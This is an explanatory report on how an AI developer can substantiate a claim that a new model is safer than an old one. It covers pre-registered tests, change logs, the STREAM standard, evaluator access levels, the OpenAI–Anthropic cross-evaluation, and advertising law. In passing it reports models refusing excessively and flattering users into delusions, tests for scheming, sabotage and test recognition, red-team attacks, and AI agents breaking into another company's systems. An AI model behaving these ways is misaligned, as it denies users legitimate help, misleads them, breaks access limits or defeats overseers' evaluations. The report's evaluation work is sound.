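| Settings and attempts | Each model as users get it, in mixed order, 14–18 September. One reply per request for the claim, and ten as an extra result | "Standard settings" |
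| Attackers | Six people with at least two years' experience of attacking language models, 40 hours each on O and 40 on N, three starting with each model. We report their results separately | "An external red team" |
| Judge | A model, with its version and prompt attached. Two people who can't see which model wrote a reply check every flagged reply and 400 others. We report error rates for O and N separately | "An AI judge with 95% accuracy" |
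| Analysis | Paired differences with 95% intervals, calculated once all the replies are in. People mark any reply that the judge can't rate | "Appropriate statistical methods" |
| Result that defeats the claim | Failure of any one of its promises | "We will weigh the evidence as a whole" |
| Registration | Deposited with an outside institute on 1 September, before N finished training | "Available on request" |

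The developer reported the sample size honestly, but a good reviewer would still tell the developer to write roughly 10,000 more requests about self-harm or drop that promise. The developer did neither, and its results support only the fallback claim.

### Logging changes after testing begins

The developer should never edit the deposited record. Instead, it should keep a dated log that records each change, the reason for it, and what the person who decided on it had already seen. The developer fills in the last column after the analysis.

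| Date | Change and reason | What the person had seen | Harmful replies before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Added N's version identifier, which didn't exist on 1 September | Nothing | No replies yet |
| 16 September | Sent 30 requests to both models again after an outage | Error messages | No effect |
| 22 September | Told the judge that a refusal that gives a helpline number isn't harmful, and had it mark all 4,000 replies again | Flagged replies, without the models' names | O: 83, then 80. N: 52, then 40 |
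| 29 September | Compared the models on long requests, because N seemed to do well on them | All the results | Not part of the claim |

The change of 22 September is sensible, but it helps N much more than O. All 15 replies concerned self-harm, and N and O have the same number of harmful replies in that category only because of the change. Under the old rule, N would have had nine more. The person who changed the rule didn't know which model had written which reply, although they might have guessed from the style. Readers can weigh all this because the log gives both counts. If the claim had held only under the new rule, the developer should have said so in the announcement too.

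### The STREAM reporting standard

A developer can use an existing format to publish all this. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, from August 2025, sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They cover the threat, how the evaluators built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, the results, the baseline, and the conclusions. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the stricter one. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

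The rules on human baselines are detailed:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them |
| Results | Summary scores | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those scores, and any differences between the people's test and the model's |
| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | What motivated people to do well, and how long they spent on a typical question |

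Motivation matters because people who don't try hard produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. For example, experts might agree in advance on what score would be worrying. A developer whose model isn't at the frontier can compare it with a stronger one. But STREAM warns of a "ratcheting" effect, in which increasingly capable comparison models hide how capable the new model is in absolute terms. The same problem can occur over a chain of releases.

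Some of the other criteria would be useful for any safety claim. The developer has to report how much time its safety team had to consider the results before launch, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. The developer can answer each question in a sentence or two, and a reader could learn a lot from "two days" or "two of our five biologists disagreed".

STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for honestly reporting a very poor test. It also doesn't fully cover red teaming or uplift trials. The developer of N can use most of it for the questions about weapons but would have to adapt it for fraud and self-harm.

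### What three developers left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 23 criteria can apply to any one test, because some are alternatives (for human or model judges, for instance). The best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

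Seven of the criteria went unmet in every report, for every test. No report gave an example question, fully explained how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what specific results would have changed the conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for a safety claim, because readers can't tell what would have shown the claim to be wrong.

Missing details can also hide a difference between an old model and a new one. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. Anyone who saw only the tie would have thought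 that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1, and under the EU Code's rules on safe reference models, such a tie can count in a new model's favour.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it had improved, but not that it beat human experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.)

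The audit covers only three reports, all from before STREAM existed, so it doesn't show that the developers ignored the standard. Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could score the reports differently. They chose reports among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. They had the impression that reporting was improving.

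*Evaluation Cards*, from 2026, brings published results together in one format but doesn't determine whether a score is good enough for safety, so readers still have to judge that. Its developers hope to link the cards to registered plans and audit records once systems for those exist.

### Three tests of a sound evaluation

The EU's Code of Practice expects developers' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

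An evaluation has internal validity if its result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. Too few requests, a judge that makes more mistakes on one model, or test questions in the training data would undermine internal validity. For N, the main evidence is the sample size, the judge's error rates and the date the developer wrote the requests.

A result has external validity if it is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The developer of N has much less evidence of this, since its own staff wrote the requests. It could compare them with a sample of harmful requests that users sent to O, and report which kinds are missing from the test.

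Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions. Publishing all 2,000 requests would make this easier, but the next model may then learn from them in training, so the next test would lose internal validity. Publishing them could also help attackers.

### What to publish and what to hold back

STREAM suggests a way out. A developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, and publishes a statement from that party. For N, the division might look like this:

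| Part of the record | Publish | Give only to an auditor or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and results | All of it, with the table that matches each element of the claim to its evidence | Nothing |
| Requests | The number on each subject, how the developer wrote them, and one example of each with dangerous details blacked out | The full list |
| Attacks | Hours spent and success rates for O and N | The methods that worked |
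| Filters | Which ones were on, and what share of harmful replies they stopped | Their exact settings, and the requests they miss |
| Judge | Version, definition of harm and error rates | The harmful replies it marked |
| Change log | Every entry | Any detail that would reveal an attack |

The outside party should state what it checked. "We have received the full list of requests" is much weaker than "we read 200 of the requests and agree that they are harmful".

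Developers also withhold information to keep competitors from copying it. That can be a fair reason, but the developer should say so rather than present a trade secret as a danger to the public. Neither competition nor public safety justifies withholding a result that is merely embarrassing.

### What outside evaluators need

To check the claim about O and N, an evaluator needs both models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that nobody can properly repeat a test on a model version without still having access to that version after newer ones replace it. They propose three levels of access, which the last column applies to the example.

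| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What an evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending requests and reading replies | Minimal | Whether the counts for O and N come out about the same |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | Also whether the filters and settings match the record |
| AL3 | All internal data, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Also whether N recognises tests more often than O, or has abilities that it didn't show |

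Charnock and colleagues think the first level might suit a minor update, the second a large jump in capability, and the third a case where the decision to release depends on the result. They also think the levels match the EU Code's three standards for "appropriate" access, which are best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. The Code doesn't define these standards in practical terms, so the AI Office could read them differently.

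Evaluators need to switch off the filters to find out how much of N's improvement comes from the filters, and the developer can allow this even at the first level. The developer also has to give evaluators enough time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the longest period that Charnock and colleagues consider is more than 20 working days. A short period also makes N look safer, since evaluators have had longer to find O's weaknesses.

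How much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model depends on what is being checked. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with a small neural network as the auditor. They varied its size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries and a larger network helped more than access to the model's internals. But that access was decisive when the auditor had to work out whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input.

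The first task resembles estimating the gap between O and N. An auditor who wants to check the counts may therefore learn more from thousands of extra queries than from access to the models' internals, but one who suspects the developer of tampering with the replies needs that access. The analogy is loose, though, because both tasks used small classifiers, not language models.

Outsiders can get very little access even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. That last condition is far too broad for checking a safety claim, because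 a developer could remove evidence against the claim along with the dangerous details.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4). Both companies used the public API and relaxed some of the filters outside the models for each other, so the results describe the models rather than ChatGPT or the Claude app.

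Anthropic's main test used an AI agent to hold more than a thousand long conversations with the models in invented situations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, in the worst cases encouraging a simulated user's delusions. o3 refused excessively in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4.

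OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They seemed somewhat easier than o3 and o4-mini to talk into breaking the rules. On questions that tested whether models make things up, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on tests of scheming.

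It would be tempting to make a league table from this, but both companies warned against precise comparisons, and the details of their tests show why:

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| In one of OpenAI's tests, it replayed conversations that testers had developed against its own models | Claude looks better at following instructions |
| OpenAI's automatic judge marked some nuanced refusals as failures, most often for Claude | Claude looks easier to attack |
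| Anthropic's software didn't keep the models' hidden reasoning between turns | o3 and o4-mini may look less capable of sabotage |
| Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 to score the conversations | Unclear. A judge may favour its own company's models, but o3 often scored as well as or better than Claude |

After reading many of the replies, OpenAI concluded that errors by the automatic grader caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on one test of attacks. A company that wanted to win could have published the automatic scores without reading the replies, and nobody outside would have known about the errors.

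Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and this also caused problems. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of all conversations. For another test, Anthropic had to change the scenario before o3 and o4-mini could take it, and Bowman and colleagues say the resulting figures aren't directly comparable with those for the other models.

The exercise was much better at finding problems than at ranking models. Each company learned of weaknesses in its own models and faults in its tests. The developer of N could learn the same things from a similar exercise with a competitor, but it shouldn't use the results to advertise that N is safer than the competitor's product. The tested models can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the two companies published their results in August.

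### Evidence before advertising

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy on substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. A developer that announces "N is safer than O" before running the tests can break this rule even if the results later support the claim. A record with a trustworthy date would help a developer show that it had its evidence before the announcement.

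How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. If a developer advertises that "tests show" something, it needs at least the tests those words imply. A vague boast such as "our best model yet" may be exempt from the rule as puffery. Developers that make precise claims therefore face the strictest legal requirements, even though those are the claims readers can check.

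In the European Union, Directive 2006/114/EC governs advertisements that identify a competitor, even by implication. The comparison must not mislead and must objectively compare features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. In *Lidl Belgium v Colruyt*, a 2006 case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "verifiable" to mean that if an advertisement doesn't list the details behind a comparison, it must tell people where and how they can readily examine them. A developer that called N safer than a rival's app based on a secret test could have trouble meeting that standard. The EU's general ban on misleading consumers still applies to a comparison with O, which doesn't identify a competitor, and courts or authorities can require a trader to prove its factual claims.

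California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The largest developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a careful record could help a developer defend itself.

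The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A false claim about N and weapons might fall under this definition, but one about N and ordinary scam emails would not. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, and Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger it.

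Illinois is due to add audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor will then be able to check a claim from 2026 only if the developer has kept the record, the saved replies, and working copies of both models.
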